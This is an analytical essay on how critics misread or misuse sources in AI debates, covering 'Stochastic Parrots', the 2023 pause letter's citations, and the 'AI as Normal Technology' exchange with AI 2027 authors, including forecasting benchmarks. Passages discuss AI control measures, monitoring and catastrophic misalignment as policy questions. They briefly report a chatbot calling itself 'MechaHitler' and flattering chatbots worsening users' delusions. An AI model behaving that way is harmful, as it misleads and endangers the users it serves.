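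Writers who attribute to the 2021 paper the theory that LLMs only repeat what they have read are attacking a straw man. One new sentence from a chatbot would refute that theory but not the paper. "Cannot reason" is also too strong a summary of the early texts, since Bender and Koller said only that the apparent ability to reason is "sometimes a mirage". But the experimental objection to the claim that LLMs lack any model of the world is sound, and Bender cannot answer it by saying that "stochastic parrot" was never a hypothesis.

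Manheim did not build a straw man. He quotes the sentence, allows that it is defensible on some interpretations, and adds "then-current", which makes the claim harder to refute. His complaint that "nobody defined it clearly" is only partly fair. Bender and Koller defined meaning, form and understanding with some care, but neither they nor the 2021 authors said what would count as a model of the world.

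A writer can also go wrong by treating the parrot metaphor as the whole paper. A discussion of whether LLMs understand language can leave out the emissions, the Reddit data and the mistranslated Facebook post without harm. Leaving them out becomes a distortion when the writer concludes that better models have made the paper obsolete, because a more capable model can still have been trained on undocumented data, and police are more likely to trust its translations.

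## The 2023 pause letter: citing critics for a conclusion they reject

In late March 2023, two years after "Stochastic Parrots" came out, the Future of Life Institute, a think tank, cited it in support of a warning about AI, and the paper's authors protested. The warning was an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), whose signatories called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. If the laboratories did not agree quickly, governments were to impose a moratorium. More than 30,000 people had signed by September, when the six months ran out, according to the Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation of Advanced AI* (2023).

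### The sentence and its footnote

The letter begins with the disputed sentence, which is about AI systems with "human-competitive intelligence". Such systems, the Institute writes, can pose "profound risks to society and humanity", and it adds that extensive research has shown this and that leading AI laboratories acknowledge it. A footnote after "research" lists twelve works. "Stochastic Parrots" comes first because the list is alphabetical by author and Bender comes before Bostrom.

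Several of the other works are about AI more advanced than today's. These include Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* and *Life 3.0* by Max Tegmark, the Institute's president. Others are about existing language models, and one of these studies their likely effect on the labour market. The Institute did not say which work supported which part of the sentence.

The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) credits the letter's text to the institute's staff, who consulted experts including Yoshua Bengio and Russell. So Russell advised on a letter that cited Bender's paper to support a claim she rejects. Bender counts an email from Russell among the sources of her phrase.

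### The reply from the paper's authors

On March 31, DAIR (2023), a research institute that Gebru founded, published a statement by the paper's four listed authors, Gebru, Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. They agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as "provenance and watermarking systems", which help people tell real text and images from machine-made ones, and wrote that they had proposed such measures in 2021. This slightly overstates their paper, which had only asked whether developers could build models whose text "would be watermarked and thus detectable".

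The four also agreed that "unelected tech leaders" should not decide the future of AI, but added that academics who depend on Silicon Valley's money should not either, and that the people AI systems harm most should have a say. Their examples included immigrants who face "digital border walls", artists whose work companies have taken, and workers with post-traumatic stress from filtering chatbot output.

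They rejected the letter's picture of the technology, calling the "powerful digital minds" imaginary and accusing the Institute of "fearmongering and AI hype". In their view, this language makes people trust a chatbot too much and blame the machine for what its makers did. They wrote that "accountability properly lies not with the artifacts but with their builders".

The four critics wanted regulation that forces companies to be open. Companies would have to make clear when people are looking at synthetic media, document and disclose their training data and model designs, and take responsibility for what their products generate. The critics also wanted regulators to prevent exploitative labour practices. They did not say whether the laboratories should pause for six months, but they objected to the Institute's reasons for asking.

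Computing's *'AI doom' letter sparks a backlash* quotes Gebru's blunter objection to the citation: "They basically say the opposite of what we say and cite our paper?" According to the paper, she said, one of the biggest harms comes from claiming that LLMs have "human-competitive intelligence".

### Other researchers in the footnote

Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* names four cited researchers who objected. Three of them, Mitchell, Gebru and Bender, co-wrote "Stochastic Parrots". Bender called some of the letter's claims "unhinged", and Mitchell complained that it was unclear what counted as "more powerful than GPT4". The Institute answered Mitchell's point in its FAQ by suggesting a limit on the computation used in a training run.

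The fourth was Shiri Dori-Hacohen of the University of Connecticut. "AI does not need to reach human-level intelligence to exacerbate those risks," she told Reuters, meaning risks such as nuclear war and climate change. Her cited paper, *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022), makes the same argument and describes several ways existing AI could make a known catastrophe more likely. An AI arms race could raise tension between nuclear powers, social media algorithms could spread false information that weakens the response to a pandemic, and automated surveillance could help a repressive government stay in power. None of these requires artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with at least human-level ability across the board, though Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen do not deny that AGI would bring dangers of its own.

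Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, also co-wrote one of the twelve works and stood by the letter. Russell and Tegmark, who each had a book on the list, signed the letter. The complaints in Reuters therefore concern two works out of twelve.

Tegmark told Reuters in reply, "If we cite someone, it just means we claim they're endorsing that sentence." He added that a citation did not mean the person endorsed the letter, or that the Institute endorsed everything the person thought.

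### How much of the sentence the paper supports

Researchers may cite a paper as evidence without sharing its conclusions. "Stochastic Parrots", by Bender and colleagues, reports that BERT's developers achieved record results on language tests. It quotes their conclusion that unsupervised pre-training is "an integral part of many language understanding systems", then rejects it. Readers can see what the developers found, what they concluded and where Bender and colleagues disagree.

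Tegmark set a stricter standard when he said that citing someone means claiming that they endorse the sentence. The footnote fails that standard, because the four do not endorse a sentence about "human-competitive intelligence" and consider the phrase itself harmful. But Tegmark may have chosen his words carelessly in an interview, so it is fairer to ask whether the paper contains evidence for the sentence, whatever its authors think of the letter.

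"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" does contain evidence of "profound risks to society". Bender and colleagues warn in the conclusion that applications meant to "believably mimic humans bring risk of extreme harms", and they want researchers to study the effects in advance to prevent "foreseeable harm to society". Gebru's word "opposite" is therefore too strong for this half of the letter's sentence. The paper has less evidence of risks to "humanity", because the harms it describes mostly fall on particular people, such as the targets of stereotypes or extremist violence. Its climate warning is broader, but is also mainly about who suffers first.

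"Stochastic Parrots" contradicts the part of the sentence about "human-competitive intelligence", because it denies that language models understand language at all. The Institute could answer that the sentence only describes what such systems *can* do and does not assert that any exist. The letter's next paragraph gives this reading some support. There the Institute claims that contemporary systems "are now becoming human-competitive at general tasks", and it cites *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* and OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, not "Stochastic Parrots".

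On that reading, however, the 2021 paper is evidence about the wrong kind of system. The Institute would have to argue that if models without understanding can do so much damage, models with human-competitive intelligence can do at least as much. This is plausible for some dangers. A more capable model would presumably help extremists who want to fill a forum with invented sympathisers. But other dangers in the paper exist because the model does not understand, such as the translation of "good morning" as "attack them", a mistake that a translator with human-competitive intelligence would not have made.

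The citation of Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen is easier to defend. Their paper is about threats to all of humanity, and the sentence does not contradict it, because saying that one kind of AI can be dangerous does not imply that other kinds are safe. But readers expect a qualification to matter. If a doctor wrote that "smoking after sixty damages the lungs" and cited a study of teenagers, the study would support the claim about smoking but make the age look like a mistake. Dori-Hacohen has a similar complaint, because she thinks the dangers do not depend on the condition at the start of the Institute's sentence.

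The Institute could have cited "Stochastic Parrots" more accurately elsewhere in the same letter, in a sentence that has no footnote. That sentence describes the pause as "stepping back from the dangerous race to ever-larger unpredictable black-box models". In 2021, Bender and colleagues had called for the field to back off "from the path of ever larger LMs". Their reasons were mostly cost, emissions and undocumented data, whereas the Institute was worried about unpredictable new abilities, but both objected to the race to build ever larger models.

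### Enlisting a critic

The Institute cited Bender and her colleagues as support and did not try to refute them, so the footnote's fault is not a straw man. Suppose Lund, the safety writer from the court interpreter example, writes, "Software that understands language as well as people do can send innocent defendants to prison, as Vega has shown." Vega did warn that mistranslations could do this, but she did not say that the software understood anything. Lund has used her reputation to support a description she would dispute, and his readers will assume that she accepts it.

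In such a case, the side-by-side test needs a different last step, which is to check whether the original supports the claim it is cited for. "Stochastic Parrots" supports a related claim, that large language models can seriously harm society, and the Institute could have fixed its sentence by making that claim instead. It could also have kept the sentence and noted that some of the cited researchers deny that the systems are intelligent.

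Nothing suggests that the Institute meant to deceive anybody. This mistake is easy to make in a bare list of twelve works, and readers who open the paper will find on its first page that language models "are not performing natural language understanding". The Institute took more care over fake signatures, another kind of false support. PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* relays a report that the signatures of Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, and the Chinese president Xi Jinping were fake. The Institute explained in its FAQ that somebody had added names maliciously, and it improved its checks. The FAQ did not mention the footnote, and in August 2026 the Institute still listed the same twelve works on its website.

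The Institute's later letters do not appear to repeat the problem. On its website, the Institute briefly presents its *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025) as a demand for a ban on developing superintelligence and its *Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) as a demand for AI that serves people. Neither presentation cites critics or any other research.

### The authors' description of the letter and the Institute

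The four researchers also summarized the Institute's views, and not entirely accurately. They wrote that the letter "addresses none of the ongoing harms" from AI, and they named three: the exploitation of workers and theft of data, the spread of synthetic media, and the concentration of power. They are right about the first, because the letter mentions neither exploitation nor data theft. They are wrong about synthetic media. The letter asks whether we should let machines "flood our information channels with propaganda and untruth", and it recommends the same watermarking that the four had praised a few lines earlier. They are partly right about the concentration of power, since the letter objects to leaving decisions to technology leaders and asks for new regulators but proposes nothing about the wealth of a few companies. They could accurately have written that the letter addresses few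 of the harms, and most of their objection would still have stood. They could also have added that the letter does not mention bias or emissions, two of the main subjects of the paper it cites, although the Institute listed both among its concerns in the FAQ it published on the same day as their statement.

They also criticised the idea that people must "adapt" to a future already settled. The Institute wrote that a pause would "give society a chance to adapt", and it referred to disruptions that AI "will cause". But it also asked whether anybody should develop nonhuman minds that might replace us, which suggests it did not think the future was settled.

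In a footnote to their statement, the four objected to the Institute's description of eugenics. The Institute had written that society "hit pause on other technologies with potentially catastrophic effects", giving as examples human cloning, changes to the human germline (which children inherit), research that makes pathogens more dangerous, and eugenics. The four wrote that eugenics is real and harmful, not "only" potentially catastrophic. They are right that "potentially" is a poor word for it, but they added "only", and the Institute was citing eugenics as something society had been right to stop.

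Their largest claim is about the Institute's aims. They called it a "longtermist organization". Longtermism is the view that improving the far future is among the most important moral tasks. They also said it is "generally aligned with" a vision in which people become "radically enhanced posthumans", settle in space and create trillions of digital people. They quoted nothing by the Institute to support this.

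"Longtermist" is a reasonable inference. Daily Nous' *A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems* quotes the Institute's stated purpose, which includes reducing "large-scale harm, catastrophe, and existential risk". The philosopher Toby Ord defines an existential risk as one that threatens humanity's long-term potential, so the term is partly longtermist. But the term alone is weak evidence, because someone can fear extinction simply because it would kill everybody now alive, and Dori-Hacohen, who objected to the letter, uses Ord's definition in her own paper.

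The posthuman part is harder to support. The best evidence for it is probably *Life 3.0*, in which Tegmark, the Institute's president, speculates about how life might spread through the universe, but his speculations are not the Institute's programme. In the letter, the Institute treats the replacement of humans by nonhuman minds as something to avoid. It also lists germline modification, an obvious way to produce enhanced humans, among the technologies that society has halted. Gebru and her co-authors had read that list, since they complained about another item on it.

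## "AI as Normal Technology": what the essay claims and what was answered

*AI as Normal Technology* is harder to summarize fairly than the pause letter, because Narayanan and Kapoor use it to set out a worldview and warn readers that they have not tried to answer every objection. The Knight Institute published the essay in April 2025. A few months later the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, published a long reply. Narayanan and Kapoor responded in September, and in November they published a joint statement with three of the people who wrote *AI 2027*.

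### From invention to diffusion

Narayanan and Kapoor use "normal technology" to describe today's AI, predict its foreseeable future and recommend how to treat it. They see AI as a tool that people can and should keep under control, and they think this requires neither drastic policies nor technical breakthroughs. They argue against treating AI as a separate species, a habit they find both in people who expect utopia and in people who expect disaster.

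Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast of slow change depends on separating four stages. Invention is the development of new methods, such as LLMs, and innovation is the development of products that use them. Adoption is a person's or firm's decision to use a product, and diffusion is the wider social process through which use grows, sometimes only after firms reorganise or legislators change the law. Narayanan and Kapoor expect delays at every stage, so a laboratory could greatly improve its models within a year without changing much in hospitals or courts.

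Narayanan and Kapoor think AI spreads most slowly where mistakes are costly. In earlier research, they collected about 50 uses of software that predicts what individuals will do or what will happen to them, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. Most of these programs relied on simple, decades-old statistical methods. Epic's tool for predicting sepsis shows why hospitals are careful. It did well in internal tests but missed two thirds of the cases in real hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it was partly repeating a diagnosis that somebody had already made.

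Where mistakes do less harm, habits and organisations still slow adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a finding that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but add that this came to between 0.5% and 3.5% of working hours. Their main historical parallel is the electric motor. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central generating station, the gains from electricity did not appear in the productivity statistics. They came when owners redesigned whole factories around the production line.

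### Limits outside the system

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that many of the limits on AI's power lie outside the AI system. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned chess within hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars also improved by practising, but this took more than two decades because safety limited how far each round of driving could go beyond the last. Much of what organisations know is not written down, and researchers usually have to try a drug or an economic policy on people to learn what it does. An AI that improves its own design would still face all of these obstacles.

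Narayanan and Kapoor write that their argument holds even if progress in methods becomes arbitrarily fast. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they say that readers who came to agree with them because OpenAI's GPT-5 was disappointing may not have understood the thesis, and that a breakthrough tomorrow should not count against it either. A safety writer who replies by pointing to a more capable model is therefore addressing invention, not their prediction about adoption and diffusion.

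Narayanan and Kapoor also prefer to discuss power, the ability to change one's environment, instead of intelligence, which they think nobody can measure on a single scale across species. Modern people can alter the climate because they have better knowledge and tools than their distant ancestors, though their bodies differ little. They accept that AI capabilities will probably increase indefinitely, but want to stop capable systems from acquiring dangerous power. They say people who expect superintelligence are pessimistic about that and concentrate on giving powerful systems the right goals.

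"AI as Normal Technology" uses "control" to mean a range of methods between trusting a model's own judgement and having a human approve its every action. These include auditing, monitoring, circuit breakers that stop a system when it crosses a threshold, and giving a program only the access it needs. The essay predicts that controlling AI will be a growing part of human work. It calls catastrophic misalignment (an advanced AI acting against its developer's intentions, with disastrous results) a "speculative" risk, because nobody knows yet whether the true risk is zero. For policy, it recommends resilience, or preparing society to absorb shocks, and opposes "nonproliferation", or limiting the number of people who can obtain powerful AI. The analysis excludes military AI.

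### Six theses and the text behind them

Narayanan and Kapoor attribute the AI Futures Project's reply to Scott Alexander, a doctor and blogger who worked on *AI 2027*, although he writes as "we". Alexander argues against six theses and quotes long passages of the essay, so readers can check many of his summaries against the quotations. The table compares these theses with what Narayanan and Kapoor wrote.

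| Thesis in the AI Futures Project reply | What Narayanan and Kapoor wrote | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced AI will be slow to diffuse once it exists | Transformative effects will take decades, and diffusion will stay slow in high-consequence tasks | Accurate as a heading, but the text under it adds that people will be unwilling to use AI |
| There are strict "speed limits" to AI progress | There are strong limits on applications and possible limits on methods | Right about applications, too strong about methods |
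| Superintelligence is somewhere between meaningless and impossible | It is incoherent or impossible, depending on the definition | Accurate |
| Control without alignment is enough to mitigate risk | Control without alignment is possible and does not seem especially hard, though alignment has its uses | Accurate, but the reply understates how capable the controlled AI would be |
| We can separate out "speculative" risks and give them low priority | Catastrophic misalignment is speculative, and governments should fund research on risks and build resilience | Partly an inference, which the reply marks as one |
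| We shouldn't prepare for risks that are not immediate enough | It is not useful to imagine a world beyond far more advanced AI, but governments should prepare now for surprises | Too strong |

Alexander objects to a view of superintelligence that Narayanan and Kapoor do hold. He cites a half-serious paper that uses their kind of reasoning to "prove" that no machine can be larger than a human. Size is hard to define, since a snake can be longer than a person but much thinner, yet everybody knows that a jumbo jet is larger than a person. In the same way, he writes, Mozart was smarter than a tree shrew, even if nobody can say whether he was smarter than Einstein. This is a fair reply to the complaint that intelligence is ill-defined, but it does not address Narayanan and Kapoor's further claim that power is what matters. Alexander says he is unsure how much depends on the issue.

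### Slow adoption becomes unwillingness

In his section on diffusion, Alexander writes that, according to the essay, people will be so concerned about safety that it may take decades for them "to be willing to use AI". But the passage he then quotes ends with a prediction about high-consequence tasks only. He also presents the obstacle as people's unwillingness, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor were writing about software that nobody can fully test in advance and about regulators such as the Food and Drug Administration. They had themselves reported that 40% of American adults already used generative AI.

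Some of his evidence counts only against the wider claim. He describes how X released an untested update of its chatbot, Grok, which then called itself "MechaHitler", and how people kept asking it factual questions. He also cites a survey in which 62% of programmers used AI to help them code. These examples show that people are willing to use AI, which Narayanan and Kapoor never denied.

Other examples do address the essay's actual claim, because they involve high-consequence tasks such as diagnosis and trade policy. Alexander cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and he suggests that officials may have used a chatbot to set American tariffs, which the government denies. In their guide, Narayanan and Kapoor reply that figures about doctors often include harmless uses, such as transcribing dictated notes. In a survey by the American Medical Association,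 about 12% of doctors said in 2024 that they asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, compared with 11% the year before. The two surveys evidently counted different things, and a doctor who asks for a second opinion still makes the decision.

Alexander's best argument about diffusion is that Narayanan and Kapoor looked at the most cautious adopters, such as hospitals and courts, when the most aggressive ones will set the pace. In *AI 2027*, the adopters that matter most are the AI laboratories, the government and the military. Laboratories can use a new model on the day they finish it, with little regulation to slow them down. This argument doesn't depend on the word "willing" and responds to what the essay says, so the section as a whole is not a straw man, though its opening sentence is. Alexander also credits Narayanan and Kapoor with honesty for saying that they excluded military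 AI, but argues that nobody can dismiss arms races while leaving the military out.

### "Far more advanced" becomes "minimally-intelligent"

The reply changes the essay's position more in its section on control, where it makes the AI less capable and treats that level as permanent. Alexander agrees that control might work indefinitely in Narayanan and Kapoor's scenario, "where AI remains minimally-intelligent and unagentic", but doubts that AI will permanently stay so incapable. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a world in which AI is "far more advanced than it is today", and they write that they are not claiming progress will stop there.

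The passage in "AI as Normal Technology" that best supports him says that AI will not be meaningfully more capable than people who have AI's help. This does set a ceiling, but a high one, because those people would be using the same advanced AI. The word "unagentic" has slightly more support. The essay calls AI a tool and predicts that safety problems will discourage companies from giving it too much autonomy. But it also discusses agents repeatedly, and one of its suggestions is to design agents whose activity people can easily see.

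Alexander illustrates his objection with a joke by the computer scientist James Mickens, who divided computer security threats into Mossad and not-Mossad. A good password protects you from ordinary criminals, but nothing protects you from Israel's foreign intelligence service if it wants you dead. Alexander compares Narayanan and Kapoor's controls to the good password. This assumes that AI will outclass human defenders even when they have AI too, which Narayanan and Kapoor deny. Alexander argues for the assumption elsewhere in the reply, so he is entitled to use it here, but readers can't tell from the phrase "minimally-intelligent" that the two sides disagree about it.

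Near the end, he gives a much better description of their scenario. Even if superintelligence is impossible, he writes, people will face beings that are as capable as the brightest humans, work many times faster, and can be copied at will by companies. Narayanan and Kapoor would not call such systems "beings", but they have to explain how people would keep control of them. This description contradicts the earlier phrase.

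### Progress in research, and Alexander's guesses

A smaller misreading concerns the pace of AI research. Alexander writes that Narayanan and Kapoor admit that research is going very fast "by all metrics" and only object that it might one day suffer from conformity. In fact they wrote that the number of papers doubles in less than two years, but that it is not clear how this translates into progress. They also suggested that conformity may already be a problem, since one design, the transformer, has dominated for most of a decade. The misreading did not help Alexander's argument, because his footnote answers their point about paper counts directly, citing better measures that include estimates by the research group Epoch of how quickly algorithms improve.

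His discussion of self-driving cars also leaves out some of Narayanan and Kapoor's reasons. He points out that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, and he concludes that anyone who expects decade-long loops is assuming that AI can't learn from fewer examples than it needs now. That objection applies to the cars. But Narayanan and Kapoor also mentioned unwritten knowledge, privacy and the harm experiments can do to society, and an AI that learns quickly still needs permission to see the data.

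Alexander deserves credit for labelling several of his inferences as inferences. He could not get Narayanan and Kapoor to commit to a date, so he used their comparison with industrialisation and electrification to infer a delay of 50 to 100 years before anything more dramatic than their scenario. He calls this "our guess at their position, not a real estimate they've made". Months later, in the joint statement, Narayanan and Kapoor said they expect humans to outperform the best AIs at many jobs for at least the next 50 years. This prediction addresses a different question, but it suggests his guess was reasonable.

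He is less careful with "speculative" risk. He first writes that Narayanan and Kapoor make no explicit recommendations and that "we interpret this" as advice not to focus on such risks. A few paragraphs later, he refers to their "dismissal" of these risks and compares it to asking policymakers to ignore "black swans", Nassim Taleb's term for events that nobody's model predicts. He is now presenting his interpretation as their position, and it doesn't fit well. They do make recommendations, including monitoring, incident reporting and research on risks, and they recommend resilience because they think nobody can foresee what will happen.

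Alexander makes a good objection to the distinction itself, and it doesn't depend on a distorted summary. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast nuclear war with the asteroid YR4, which astronomers once gave a 2% chance of hitting Earth in 2032. More measurements settled the question about the asteroid, but no observation will settle whether a nuclear war is coming. Alexander replies that forecasters disagree about nuclear war too. On the forecasting site Metaculus, a quarter of them put the chance of one before 2050 at 16% or less, and another quarter put it at 40% or more. He concludes that nuclear war and AI catastrophe differ in degree, not in kind.

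The thesis about risks that are "insufficiently immediate" has a basis in one passage, where Narayanan and Kapoor compare planning for the world after their scenario to trying to predict electricity at the start of the Industrial Revolution. Alexander objects that people regularly regret such patience, and he gives climate change, government debt, antibiotic resistance and expensive housing as examples. This is a good argument against waiting, but not against Narayanan and Kapoor, who define resilience as taking action now. Alexander also softens it by calling them "maybe 75% allies".

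### A charge in the other direction

The AI Futures Project also accuses Narayanan and Kapoor of attacking a straw man. In the disputed passage, they claim that nonproliferation might help to contain a superintelligence but would concentrate the market, while fostering open-source AI would help with normal technology but might release a superintelligence that nobody can control. Alexander answers that his group does not want to ban open-source AI while leaving companies alone, and that perhaps no safety group wants this.

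Narayanan and Kapoor do not attribute that proposal to anybody in the passage. They were comparing the effects of policies, so Alexander's charge fails as he states it. Elsewhere they do list a ban on open-weight models (which anyone can download and run) as an example of nonproliferation, without naming anybody who advocates one. It is reasonable to complain about that, especially since Alexander reports that most attempts at regulation have made exceptions for open-source projects.

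Narayanan and Kapoor also wrote that current AI safety research "does not embrace the normal technology view" and called for more funding for research that does. Alexander says this is false unless safety research is defined very narrowly, because papers on bias and fairness at major conferences outnumber papers on catastrophic misalignment by at least ten to one. Both sides may be right under their own definitions. If "AI safety research" means research on catastrophic risk, Narayanan and Kapoor describe its focus correctly. If it means all research on harm from AI, Alexander is right, and Narayanan and Kapoor's proposed compromise would give more money to the side that already has most of it.

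### "Mostly talks past us"

In the guide, Narayanan and Kapoor thank Alexander for a good-faith effort but write that his reply "mostly talks past us", meaning that he reads their claims through his own assumptions. They decline to answer point by point because they expect they would talk past him too.

Their first example is recursive self-improvement. Alexander considers it the main disagreement and is surprised that they hardly discuss it. He notes that the subject is "something of a sideshow" in their essay, so this is not a clear case of misreading. They admit that they "could have been much more explicit". They think better technical design cannot overcome external bottlenecks, so they do not expect self-improvement to lead to superintelligence. In a footnote they add that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if somebody achieves recursive self-improvement.

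Their guide then overstates the essay, saying it explained why AI researchers are "nowhere close" to recursive self-improvement. The essay gives some reasons for doubt, such as conformity among researchers, but its direct statement is milder. It says that self-improvement in methods is perhaps possible and that a gradual increase in automation is more likely than a single sudden moment. Alexander replied that he agreed, because nothing in his team's model is discontinuous, though a continuous rise can still be very fast.

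They also concede that, although they explained what "normal" means, they should have been clearer that it doesn't mean mundane or predictable. For example, chatbots have already surprised most observers with "AI psychosis", in which a flattering chatbot seems to worsen a user's delusions. Ideally, they would have called the essay "AI as Technology", but they thought this title would not show what they were arguing against. They object to the label "AI skeptics", although they are certainly sceptical about speed.

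Alexander mistakenly calls the essay "AI As A Normal Technology". Narayanan and Kapoor explain that they left out the "a" on purpose, because they were not sorting technologies into normal and abnormal ones. The mistake does little harm, since two months after the guide appeared they signed a statement whose first heading says that AI will be "a normal technology" before a certain point.

The word "normal" also confused readers who were not trying to refute the essay. In *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer*, a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum asks how "normal" can describe a world where chief executives leave most big decisions to AI, as Narayanan seemed to predict in an interview. The contributor worries about having misunderstood the view, and a commenter agrees that the phrase is easy to misinterpret and recommends the guide.

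### Whether the reply treats human ability as biological

Narayanan and Kapoor's best example of the two sides talking past each other concerns forecasting. They had written that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at predicting geopolitical events, because human performance is already close to the "irreducible error" due to chance. In the guide, they say Alexander answered with a point about human biological limits, quoting his remark that nothing on the African savanna selected our ancestors for good forecasting. Since they had argued that human ability depends on tools, not biology, they ask whether he thinks they expect a time-travelling savanna-dweller to predict elections.

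Narayanan and Kapoor's summary of him is incomplete. Most of his section is about how people improved without any biological change. He describes the "superforecasters" whom the psychologist Philip Tetlock identified, and the methods that Metaculus developed around 2015 to combine many people's forecasts. He praises Narayanan and Kapoor for correctly naming teams with simple tools as the state of the art. He argues that experts in 1980 or 2010 would have put the limit of human forecasting too low, so there is no reason to put it at today's level. He mentions the savanna only at the end, and concedes in a footnote that forecasting may be near its limit. Narayanan and Kapoor do mention his point that human performance changes, and reply that this is central to their thesis.

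Both sides bear some responsibility for the misunderstanding. An "unavoidable error" that people have almost reached sounds like a fixed number, and Alexander read it that way. The guide makes the essay's claim clearer by explaining that the limit moves as polling and training improve. Past improvement by human forecasters is therefore no objection to the clarified claim. Alexander would need evidence that AI can gain a decisive advantage over trained people with good data, as it did in chess, where Narayanan and Kapoor accept that the human partner adds almost nothing.

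### Have the forecasting and persuasion predictions failed?

The Knight Institute essay "AI as Normal Technology" makes the precisely scoped prediction that AI will not "meaningfully outperform" trained humans, "particularly" teams and "especially" teams with simple automated tools, at forecasting geopolitical events. It predicts the same for persuading people to act against their own self-interest.

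Researchers usually grade forecasts with the Brier score, the average squared distance between the probabilities a forecaster gave and what happened:

BS = (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

N is the number of questions, pᵢ is the probability given to event i, and oᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, the language model GPT-4.5 scored 0.101 in tests by the Forecasting Research Institute, and superforecasters scored 0.081. By October 2025 language models had overtaken the median member of the public.

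The gap has since narrowed. According to Lightning Rod's *AI reaches human superforecaster range*, the median superforecaster still led the institute's ranking, but the difference from the best AI systems was no longer statistically significant. Lightning Rod sells AI forecasting, and it concedes that the human panel last answered questions in 2024, on a different set. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a 2026 post on Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, said the very best humans were still slightly ahead in theory and predicted parity in about six months. Some superforecasters no longer felt confident of beating the bots. Parity would be a remarkable achievement for AI, but it would be consistent with Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, which was only that AI would not do meaningfully better.

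The Metaculus Cup is an appealing test because humans and AIs answer the same questions. In the Spring 2026 Cup, one of Metaculus's own bots, which used Claude Sonnet 4.5, came 33rd in a field of 1,130 humans. It also came 33rd among the 54 people who answered most of the questions. A first place for an AI would be much stronger evidence, but it still wouldn't be a refutation, because luck matters a lot in a season of only about fifty questions. Suppose the difference between two forecasters' scores has a standard deviation of 0.15 across questions. Over fifty questions, the standard error of the average difference is then 0.15/√50, or about 0.021, which is as large as the whole gap between GPT-4.5 and the superforecasters.

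The Cup also ranks entrants individually, while Narayanan and Kapoor were most confident about teams. But they wrote "trained humans" and mentioned teams only as the strongest case, so their prediction would be wrong as worded if AIs clearly beat individual superforecasters over several seasons. They could then keep only the narrower claim about teams.

The persuasion prediction is harder to test, because an experiment has to ask people to do something that harms them. An AI that raised twice as much money for charity as professional fundraisers would certainly outperform trained humans by a meaningful margin.

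That result still wouldn't refute the prediction, because giving to charity is not clearly against one's own interest. Narayanan and Kapoor made this point in the essay itself when they discussed an experiment in which a language model tried to get people to give up a £20 bonus to charity. They noted that people often donate voluntarily, and they wanted evidence about persuading people to do something dangerous or seriously costly.

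If an AI far outperformed professional fundraisers, that would still damage the reason behind Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction. They gave persuasion as an area where human performance is already near the limit. Such a result would mean the professionals were not near the limit of fundraising, and it would then be unclear why humans should be near the limit for more harmful requests. A safety writer could fairly say that their case was weaker, but not that their prediction was false, because the prediction is about persuading people to act "against their own self-interest".

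### The joint statement

On November 12, 2025, Asterisk published the statement by Narayanan, Kapoor and three members of the *AI 2027* team, Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and a colleague named Thomas. Alexander was not among them. Nicholas Carlini, a computer scientist who also signed, wrote the first draft after talking to the others, and they revised it until everyone accepted how it described their views. The idea came from a July workshop where participants spent two days looking for strong disagreements about the near future and found none.

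In the statement, the signatories define "strong AGI" as AI that can learn, adapt, work autonomously and cooperate at least as well as the best humans. They all expect AI to be a normal technology until strong AGI exists, spreading fairly gradually as industries come to trust it. For the period before strong AGI, the three *AI 2027* writers thus accepted something close to the view that Alexander had disputed with figures about doctors and lawyers. In return, Narayanan and Kapoor conceded that if anybody develops and deploys strong AGI within the next decade, the world will not be normal and their view will have failed or stopped being useful.

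The two sides still disagree about how likely strong AGI is. The three *AI 2027* writers gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035 for it, somewhat later than when they published the scenario. Narayanan and Kapoor think nobody will produce it in a laboratory by enlarging language models, because it would need long practice in the real world. Both sides expected AI to match or beat human experts on most existing benchmarks within a few years, but Narayanan and Kapoor think such tests show little about whether AI can do a whole job, while the *AI 2027* writers treat some of them as evidence about how soon AI will automate AI research.

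The passage on alignment summarizes both positions better than anything either side had published alone. All the signatories agree that alignment is unsolved, deserves research, and shouldn't be relied on as the only defence. Narayanan and Kapoor think other controls will help manage AI's effects. The other three agree about weaker systems but expect those controls to fail as AIs become superhuman. A reader of Alexander's table of theses might have concluded that Narayanan and Kapoor think alignment doesn't matter.

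They also agree that current AIs should not have autonomous control over critical systems, that developers should be transparent and submit to audits, and that rapidly improving AI in secret would be dangerous.

### Criticism on LessWrong in 2026

Some of the misreadings reappeared the following year in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a post by a blogger who writes as oliviahelens, which also appeared on LessWrong. It repeats several of Alexander's arguments with newer examples. The blogger concedes that Narayanan and Kapoor may be entirely right about diffusion but says this has no bearing on whether AI is normal. For Narayanan and Kapoor, however, spreading the way earlier technologies did is a large part of what "normal" means. The blogger uses the word for a technology that doesn't change what it is to be human, and so doesn't address their claim.

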